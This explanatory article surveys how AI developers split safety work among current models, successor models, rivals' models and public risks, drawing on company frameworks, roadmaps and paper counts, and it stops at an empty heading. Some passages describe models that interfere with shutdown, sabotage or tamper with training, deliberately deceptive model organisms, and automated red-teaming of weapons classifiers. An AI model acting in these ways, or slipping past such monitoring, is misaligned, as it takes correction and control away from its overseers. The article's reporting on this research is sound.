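# How AI developers divide safety effort among current, successor and other developers' systems

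## What safety effort is and where it can go

Safety effort is the staff time, computing power (compute), money and accepted delay that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) puts into reducing the harm AI could do. Companies count compute in chip-hours or in the money they spend on it. The harm ranges from a chatbot helping someone build a weapon to an AI agent breaking into another firm's computers.

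Most of what follows concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). None of them can do all the safety work that might be useful, so each has to choose how to divide its effort between the models it sells now, the models it will build next, the models other people build, and dangers to society that no single model creates. How developers divide their effort is a factual question, and answering it does not settle the ethical question of how they should. A company might be right to put nearly all its safety effort into its current product if most of the harm arises there or if the lessons carry over to later models.

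### The four targets

A current system is a model that a developer already offers to customers or uses internally. Anthropic protects its current systems partly by running classifiers, AI programs that sort text into categories, alongside Claude to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a version that the company ran for a month on the traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which customers were using at the time.

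A successor system is a more capable model that the same developer is training or expects to build. OpenAI's project on safety cases is aimed at successor systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system; the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning is the phase of training in which a model attempts tasks many times and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.) OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and had so far written only early guidelines.

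Other developers' systems are models from anyone outside the company, including rivals and open-weight developers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers, is a project for other developers' systems. An outside developer writes its own content policy, and the classifier sorts messages according to it. OpenAI first built the approach for internal use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, and then released the models under a free licence. OpenAI recommends them for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier of their own and can tolerate slower answers.

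Finally, a public risk is a risk to society from AI in general that no company can remove by adding safeguards to its own model. For example, if Anthropic kept every criminal from using Claude, some would hack with another model. Repairing a flaw in widely used software stops attackers from exploiting it, whichever model they use. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword to the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in such software. That figure does not measure how many of the flaws have been repaired, or how much staff time and compute Anthropic contributed. Defence against AI-enabled biological threats, which OpenAI lists among its aims, also addresses a public risk.

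Parts of this division are some years old. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) distinguished managing the risks of current systems from preparing for future, more dangerous ones. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguished research on developing safe models from corrections to models already in use, and both from "systemic" safety, which concerns the settings where AI operates.

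### The four resources

Staff time runs short because some safety work still needs a person's judgment, and AI systems produce far more activity than people can read. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic released in September 2026, the company's software for reviewing AI agents' finished work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. Testing also takes time. For the weapons classifier alone, Anthropic counted more than 1,700 hours (roughly one person's working year) of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard.

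Compute is scarce because the same chips could serve customers or train the next model. The first generation of Anthropic's weapons classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the company's technical paper on the later version, reports that the overhead and extra refusals limited the system's deployment. Safety research also needs chips. Anthropic estimated that it used about 6% of the company's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That share is a poor measure of total safety effort because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, a caveat that IT之家 attributes to Anthropic.

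Money pays for the staff and the chips, and every other part of the business competes for it. It should be treated separately because a developer can spend it outside the company, for example by giving a grant to a university or paying outsiders to find holes in its safeguards. Senior researchers are harder to lend out. Money also takes time to turn into the other resources, so even a developer with a large budget can't build an experienced safety team within a month.

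The safety resource that outsiders most easily overlook is delay, which means holding back training or a release so that safety work can catch up. In August 2026, after a security incident and early signs that its upcoming model Astra had dangerous hacking ability, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models bound for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Such a delay may add little to the safety budget, but it postpones revenue and lets rivals who do not pause gain ground.

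Compute is also replacing some of researchers' time. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, by the company's own index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of this work AI performs and how they allocate compute. Each year, a headcount of safety researchers will, on its own, become a less reliable measure of how much safety research a company does.

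### The stages of a model's life

Where safety effort goes also depends on a model's stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. The details below come from a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

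Research includes training, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters, first on large amounts of text and then through reinforcement learning, and tests the result along the way. OpenAI does this in sandboxes, closed computing environments without internet access. It reasons that alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm by itself, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The model has not yet finished its safety training, and it takes huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Researchers may also run it on a larger scale than any customer would; OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on one mathematical problem. If something goes wrong, a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

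Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for their ordinary work. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet and the company's chat channels, source code and infrastructure, so isolation is no longer a sufficient safeguard. Before this step, the company tests how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real programming sessions. It also installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have, and monitors everything the model generates.

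Release, or external deployment, brings many more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI runs further safety tests before release and publishes the results in a document called a system card. It also has outside parties test its most capable models. Monitoring continues after release, with AI agents and human reviewers looking for misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model itself. They can compare activity across several accounts, which a filter on a single conversation cannot do.

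Pre-deployment work takes place before a model's release, while post-deployment work concerns how the model behaves and affects people once it is in use. These categories do not match the division between current and successor systems exactly. A model that only employees use is already a current system, even though it has not reached customers. A large developer will also often have models at several stages at once, and a successor system can become a current one within a month. OpenAI's stages are specific to that company, but developers commonly spread checks over a model's life. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists capability tests before deployment, during training and after deployment among the features that developers' policies share.

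### Work that serves several targets

Some of the effort Anthropic put into the weapons classifier for its current systems also goes to their successors, although nobody can tell in advance how much. The classifier works in two steps. A check that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a classifier that uses more compute examines only the exchanges that the first check flags. This design cut the extra compute from 23.7% to about 1%. Anthropic measured refusals of harmless questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and estimated the extra compute for Claude Opus 4.0, so the design is not tied to one model. When Anthropic releases a new model, its staff can reuse the written rules about what to block, much of the training data and the two-step structure. They would normally have to refit the parts that depend on a particular model's inner workings.

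Publication extends the benefit to rivals. Anthropic has published the method in a paper, and a competitor with enough engineers could build its own version. The company went further with a related classifier for nuclear weapons questions, which it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic. It also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint for any developer that wants to work with the NNSA. The blueprint makes other developers' systems safer only if they use it, so only part of the classifier's cost should count as effort on those systems.

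Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, raises the same difficulty. Many researchers pursue it in the hope of detecting hidden goals in future, more capable systems, so it might be classed as work on successor systems. But Anthropic also drew on its interpretability research for the first check in its classifier, a probe that applies a simple test to the model's internal activity. The probe takes little compute, which makes a current system less expensive to protect. Delaney and colleagues also consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some work on resisting attacks could teach attackers what they have to overcome.

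A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do serious harm, either when asked to or when acting on its own. OpenAI ran such tests on Astra and concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, is a published policy that ties required safeguards to levels of capability. A model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so the test result affects both the product customers will get and how training can continue. OpenAI can repeat the test on its next model, other developers could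 adopt it if OpenAI shared the details, and people who defend computer networks can treat the finding as a warning.

Anyone reporting how a company divides its safety effort has to pick a rule for such cases, and two honest reports could disagree because they use different rules. Delaney and colleagues sorted research papers by topic and put each paper that fitted several categories in the one that fitted best. This works for counting papers, but it hides the overlap. One could instead sort work by its original purpose, by the model on which staff first used it, or by who eventually benefits. The nuclear classifier would count wholly as effort on a current system if sorted by first use, but only partly if sorted by eventual benefit.

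### Safety work that also raises capability

It can be unclear whether a piece of work counts as safety effort. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also made chatbots much better at answering questions. Delaney and colleagues conclude that no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research. They add that this overlap gives companies a commercial reason not to publish some safety results, since they could help a competitor improve its product.

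Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how much safety benchmarks overlap with capability. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce several dozen language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to one capability score per model. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by that score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a common test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with the amount of compute used in training. Capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so by this measure MT-Bench was at least as much a test of capability as they were. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher "alignment" score as progress on safety, which is the practice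 the title refers to.

This evidence is limited to models from 2024 or earlier, and it shows what a benchmark measures across many models, not what a given technique does to one model. People also disagree about whether work on human preferences should count as safety work, partly because they define the term differently. Its defenders argue that a capable system that misreads its users' intentions is dangerous, so teaching it to follow those intentions improves safety even if customers like the result. Critics reply that people prefer cleverer assistants, so training a model to please them is largely training it to be cleverer.

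*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging research by whether it improves the balance between safety and capability. It calls the boost that safety work gives to general ability a "capabilities externality". Better detection of unusual inputs passes this test, because researchers have improved it without a substantial gain in general accuracy. RLHF is harder to classify as safety or product work. Much of its benefit goes to the product that customers already use, so if two companies have the same staff doing the same work, the one that counts RLHF as safety will report a larger safety total, and a larger share for current systems, than the one that counts it as product development.

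## What developers say they do

Developers' charters, safety frameworks, research agendas and policy papers are the most direct evidence of where each company intends its safety effort to go, but they rarely give amounts. The best-known exception is OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. Otherwise, readers have to infer the intended division from what a company promises, which models the promise covers, and whether it has a deadline.

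### OpenAI's charter and safety teams

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

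Taken literally, the clause would put much of OpenAI to work on the safety of another developer's system. It would be hard to apply because OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or name anyone outside the company to decide whether a rival had met the condition. The clause is also written for a case in which one project pulls ahead, whereas by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all releasing models near the frontier. The charter also includes a reason to keep competing. OpenAI wrote that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, so it had to be at the cutting edge of capability to influence how AGI affects society.

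By the end of 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety staff largely by how advanced the models were. The Safety Systems team worked on deployed models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Preparedness team studied dangers from frontier models, including ones still in development. The Superalignment team worked on superintelligent models, which would be far more capable than any person and did not yet exist. Two of the three teams focused mainly on successor systems, and none focused mainly on other developers' models. The boundaries were loose, though, and when OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, it said its existing safety work, including that of Safety Systems, covered new models both before and after deployment.

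In May 2024 the leaders of the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI may have continued the work elsewhere, but outsiders could no longer tell from its list of teams how much it meant to invest in the safety of its most distant successor systems.

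The Preparedness work had more lasting results. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of the Preparedness Framework and set up a Safety Advisory Group. In the framework's second version, OpenAI describes the group as company leaders who recommend what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can reject their recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it also reserved the right to adjust its requirements, which could include relaxing safeguards on its own models, if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. This differs from the charter, which treated a rival's progress as a possible reason to help that rival.

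### OpenAI's plans in 2026

OpenAI's November 2026 account of managing risk across three stages, from training to deployment, is almost entirely about its own models. 日本時事新聞 lists four layers of protection behind these stages: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can intervene.

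Several of the promises are specific enough for an employee or auditor to check. OpenAI is prepared to stop training or withhold a model if the evidence of safety falls short of its standard. It also promises to investigate any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclose the failure where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, so the final decision about disclosure stays inside the company.

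Parts of the plan reach beyond OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's investigators look for customers who practise distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Stopping them protects OpenAI's business and may also keep a capable copy without safeguards out of circulation. The plan also includes two programmes that give vetted users stronger capabilities than the public gets, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for life scientists. OpenAI counts both as safeguards because they narrow attackers' access. Whether they reduce public risk depends on what the defenders and scientists do with the models.

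OpenAI's policy papers are a better guide to its approach to rivals' systems and public risks. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common transparency rules for frontier developers and for public institutions that can test models before release. OpenAI also wants governments to impose security duties on developers, on the firms that host models and on the businesses and people who use them. It argues that defenders have a brief advantage, a "defender's window", before dangerous hacking abilities become widely available. The third part of the programme is pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon".

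Many of these are requests to governments, as is OpenAI's call for mandatory safety documentation during frontier training. They show that OpenAI regards other developers' models as a problem and expects the law to address much of it.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's plan for other developers' systems depends on imitation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this the "race to the top", the theory that a company that builds AI carefully can lead its competitors to do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt a safety technique once Anthropic publishes it. A reputation for responsible practice attracts talented people, which gives competitors a reason to act responsibly too. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee the industry.

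Amodei gives the most detail about hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a particular practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

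If Amodei is right, Anthropic does not need a large separate budget for other developers' systems, because a safeguard on Claude also sets an example that spreads to rivals' models with little extra work. But this makes it very hard to check how Anthropic intends to divide its effort, since almost any work on Claude could count towards both. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The pressure he describes should also be weakest on developers who do not compete for the same researchers or customers, such as someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

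Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over others, but being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, only less powerfully, but he doesn't estimate how much less. If Anthropic would keep most of its influence from second place, the strategy gives it little reason to build the most capable model, but if it would lose nearly all of it, then on Amodei's reasoning it has to do some capability research to make other developers' systems safer.

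Amodei had defended the theory a month earlier against Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, in an exchange reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin pointed to Anthropic's compute deals worth $500 billion, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of its safety framework that dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop. He also quoted the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model, and support for SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. He called the compute deals and research spending ordinary business, argued that the framework needed flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better.

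Neither list establishes how Anthropic divides its effort, but Amodei's examples do cover several targets. The biological safeguards protect a current system, while SB 53 also binds other developers. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, accepts that the choices were costly but thinks outside considerations forced some of them. The forced choices would be weaker evidence of what Anthropic does when it can choose freely.

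### Public benefit and the rule for what stays inside

Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, which the company plans to publish every year, groups its aims under five "pillars". The first is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, so that developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm. This covers Anthropic's current and successor systems, and other developers' systems if the solutions carry over. The second is for developers everywhere to follow safe practices, sustained by industry norms and enforced by regulation. The third is for AI to strengthen democracy and global stability, which Anthropic takes to include democracies holding the lead in AI. The last two concern prosperity and the sharing of benefits.

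Much of the work under the last two pillars aims to do good with AI rather than reduce harm from it, so it is not safety effort. The third is harder to classify, because people who fear authoritarian control of AI will see a democratic lead as protection against a public risk, while those who fear the race itself will see it as pressure to spend less time on safety. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei separates areas where Anthropic directly controls the outcome from those where it can succeed only with other people, organisations and governments. The second pillar plainly belongs to the latter group, so Anthropic could put a lot of effort into it and still fail.

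Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) comes closer to a rule for dividing effort. Most of Anthropic's mission work, including safety and interpretability research, has both public and commercial value, so it stays inside the company. A new Public Benefit Fund is meant to give Anthropic more freedom to do other things, such as donate large sums to charities or pay particular groups directly. As an example, Anthropic cites the public risk that AI may make many workers' jobs less secure.

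If shareholders approve, the fund will start with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. By this reasoning, safety work that also helps the business gets the company's own researchers and chips, while some work on public risks would depend on a fund whose resources vary with the share price. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and chose a legal form that allows it to switch between kinds of giving. The pledge therefore doesn't determine how much will go to reducing harm rather than spreading benefits.

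### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, misuse safeguards, alignment and policy, some of which have deadlines. The Roadmap is part of the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose third version took effect in February. That version also has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

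How firmly the goals bind Anthropic is open to interpretation. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the whole policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Anthropic writes that the Roadmap may change, but that it will try not to weaken goals simply because it failed to carry them out.

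On October 19, 2026, Anthropic had five dated goals:

- A policy proposal on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, by December 15, 2026.
- A system that investigates attempted attacks with little or no human involvement, initially for cyberattacks on some of its products, by January 1, 2027.
- Central records of all critical AI development work inside the company, which AI would search for signs of sabotage, theft or other misconduct by people or models, also by January 1, 2027.
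- A policy framework for the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided against publishing one, by January 15, 2027.
- A strong majority of a long list of security improvements, by July 1, 2027.

The two policy goals concern the whole industry, while the other three protect Anthropic's own models and internal work. These counts are a poor guide to effort, because a small team could write a policy paper, whereas Anthropic describes the security work as a large, wide-reaching project. The automated investigations are mainly for current systems. The central records would help with successors, since they are meant to show whether anyone, including a model, has tampered with training.

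Anthropic no longer has a dated goal specifically for alignment. It retired the previous one in October. That goal involved Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have. The company had planned to check a sample of its training data against the constitution, use interpretability in its alignment assessments and test those assessments on deliberately misaligned models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the data checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and the company tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It still promises to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a revised version.

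Anthropic's team page, *Alignment*, describes ongoing work to keep future models helpful, honest and harmless, and to develop the persona of its present assistant. But this work currently has fewer deadlines that outsiders can judge it against than security work does.

The log of changes records a choice between two pieces of safety work, which developers seldom explain in public. In February Anthropic planned "moonshot" security projects against the best-resourced attackers it might face in future. One was a small trial of how its research would run on isolated networks. In May it postponed the first phase of that trial from May 15 to September 30 to free resources for general security improvements, which it expected to make a greater difference to safety. Early discussions had also made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Anthropic thus moved effort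 from a speculative defence for later systems to broader hardening that it could begin at once.

By October, Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved both moonshot goals in substance. For the first, it had built prototype environments to learn how much extreme security would slow its researchers, but had not focused on the matching physical controls. For the second, it had built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of model weights, the parameters that training produces. This could expose an attacker who had secretly altered the model.

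The clearest success was in red-teaming. Anthropic had set a goal of developing an internal method that could find weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It compared an automated system with the bounty on eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty took weeks or months. Anthropic had named the test in advance and finished almost three months early, but it also did the judging.

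Anthropic thinks its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields including AI as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the security improvements are not due until July. Successor systems with those abilities could therefore arrive before the improvements are finished.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is unusually explicit about which risks it leaves aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), by Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at the company, sorts severe harms into four categories by cause. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. In mistakes, the AI causes harm without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with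 no single one at fault.

The paper covers misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should reduce them. It leaves out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer has little power to create. Structural risks overlap heavily with public risks. A company can have good reason to leave them out of a technical agenda, but someone else then has to deal with them.

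Google DeepMind plans to counter misuse by testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if it does, restricting access, monitoring use and protecting the weights from theft. It plans two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge answers they could not assess unaided. The second is to limit and monitor what the model does, on the assumption that it might be hostile.

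Most of this effort goes to successor systems, but it depends on those systems developing gradually from current ones. The paper assumes that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, without large sudden jumps, as developers add compute and research effort. Researchers can then try their methods on today's models and adjust them as the models improve. If a successor differed sharply from its predecessor, some of that work could be of little use when the company most needed it.

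The September 2025 version of Google's safety framework added harmful manipulation, meaning AI that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Large-scale manipulation would endanger society, but the framework still addresses it through safeguards on Google's own models. In the February 2025 version, Google had warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's provision about unsafe rivals is similar, in that both companies present some of their own safety effort as conditional on what others do.

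### Meta, SpaceXAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) is narrower. It covers catastrophic misuse involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and omits loss of control by the developer. Meta promised not to release a model it rated "high" risk, and to stop developing one it rated "critical", until it had reduced the danger. METR notes that such policies commonly include conditions for halting development. Meta rates a model critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the framework uses other developers' systems mainly as a baseline. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, Meta's is less likely to count as critical.

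SpaceXAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, published its *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025, when it was called xAI. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and it sets numerical limits for deployment. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about topics such as biological weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders with access to the model can test whether it meets these limits. However, the honesty limit is very lenient, and both limits concern SpaceXAI's own models.

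Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state-backed developer of open-weight models, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. It sets "yellow lines", early warnings that call for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and "red lines", at which development or release should stop. The framework is broader than Meta's or SpaceXAI's because it covers accidents and systemic risks to society as well as misuse and loss of control. The two organisations also wrote it as guidance for other developers of general-purpose AI. Other Chinese companies may have quite different priorities.

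### Comparing the documents

The table sorts the main documents by the targets they cover. "Limited" means that a document covers a target only through work done mainly for another purpose.

| Document | Current systems | Successor systems | Other developers' systems | Public risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Limited | Research to make AGI safe | Promise to assist a rival close to AGI | Avoiding harmful uses and undue concentration of power |
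| OpenAI, training to deployment | Classifiers, monitoring and investigations | Isolation and reviews between stages | Limited: action against copying | Limited: access for vetted defenders |
| OpenAI, policy paper | Security duties for developers and users | Testing before release; pacing | Common rules for frontier developers | Help for cyber defenders |
| Amodei, race to the top | Safeguards that others can copy | Careful training; pacing | Imitation, through publication and hiring | Better public oversight |
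| Anthropic, five pillars | Technical safety | Technical safety | Safe practice everywhere, backed by law | Stability; some work on prosperity |
| Anthropic, Roadmap | Investigation of attacks | Security and records of development | Two policy proposals | Limited: advice on biological threats |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 paper | Limited: a place to try methods | Misuse and misalignment | Limited: published methods | Set aside as structural risks |
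| Meta, framework | Conditions for release | Conditions for halting development | Limited: a baseline for risk | Limited |
| SpaceXAI, framework | Numerical thresholds | Same thresholds for later models | Limited | Limited |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, framework | Warning lines and safeguards | Red lines for halting development | Guidance for other developers | Systemic risks |

Developers make their most concrete promises about their own models, where they can test a classifier or halt a training run themselves. For rivals' systems and public risks, they mostly offer publications, proposals and requests to governments. This difference may reflect what a company can control as much as how highly it ranks each danger.

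A company's stated intention is most useful as evidence when others could tell if the company failed to fulfil it. Anthropic's deadlines and SpaceXAI's thresholds meet that standard, but an aim such as safe practice everywhere is too vague for anyone to show that the company has failed. Even when goals have dates, the company itself usually judges whether it has met them. Anthropic also redacts parts of its public Roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, receive the complete version and could object if the public version were misleading.

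A developer's conduct can also cast doubt on what it publishes. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft law Anthropic circulated in Congress was much weaker than an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had long argued that leading in AI would earn it influence in Washington, which it could use to press for adequate rules. If Hashim's reading of the draft is correct, Anthropic used some of that influence to seek weaker rules for its competitors and itself, contrary to the second pillar of its own report.

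What a developer leaves unsaid is weaker evidence of how it divides its safety effort than what it does. Google DeepMind's technical paper leaves out structural risks, but policy staff elsewhere in Google could be working on them. A company may also keep quiet about security work to avoid informing attackers.

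## What counts of published research show

Unlike a charter or a framework, a published paper is evidence that a company did some work. Several researchers have therefore counted developers' papers by topic to see which safety problems get attention. These counts are good evidence of what developers publish but weaker evidence of how they divide their effort, because one paper may take a week and another a year, and much safety work never becomes a paper.

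### Technical safety papers, 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The term means developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accidents. To be included, a paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed one of the three companies as an affiliation. The researchers sorted the papers by title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

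Thirty-one papers (39%) were about better ways of using human feedback in training, and 19 (24%), most of them from Anthropic, were about interpretability. Ten were about robustness, which means keeping models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs, and nine were about safety evaluations. There were three papers each on power-seeking and honesty. Two were about unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, and two were about "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI that are safer than today's from the start. One paper was about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them.

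Two topics, multi-agent safety and control, had no papers. Multi-agent safety concerns accidents and collusion when AI systems interact. Control aims to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted model inspect the code the first model writes.

To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also considered how research on each topic would help a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. RLHF helps with all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Other feedback research is less useful to a business. One example is "debate", in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. It was far from ready for use in products, so the researchers expected companies to favour methods that would benefit them sooner.

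Delaney and colleagues expected work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning to grow somewhat, but they expected three topics to progress slowly without outside money: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. A company that builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage regulation. It may also create evidence that it knew about a danger, which could count against it in court. When agents from several companies cause an accident together, it's hard to say whose fault it was, so no company has much reason to prevent it. Safety by design would require companies to move away from deep learning, which their products depend on.

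One reader asked Delaney and colleagues why they had left control off their list of neglected topics, since it had no papers and companies seemed to have little incentive to pursue it. They reasoned that nothing about control conflicts with a company's interests, so developers would take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. This argument is based on incentives and leaves out the values of staff and executives, which may matter a good deal. Delaney and colleagues themselves suggest that Anthropic's many interpretability papers could reflect the company's history more than any commercial motive.

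The sample is also small enough that a few missing papers could change the results. Errors in the code excluded some relevant papers from the first version of the study, and the researchers issued a correction in September 2024. Even the corrected version has no multi-agent papers from Google DeepMind, although the company has a team on the subject and helped develop Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents. The study left out such papers because, for example, the first author was from elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

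Delaney and colleagues deliberately excluded systemic safety and corrections to models already in use. Their percentages therefore describe only how companies divide effort within the technical work of building safe models. They can't show whether companies favour that work over protecting current users or reducing public risks.

### Research before and after release

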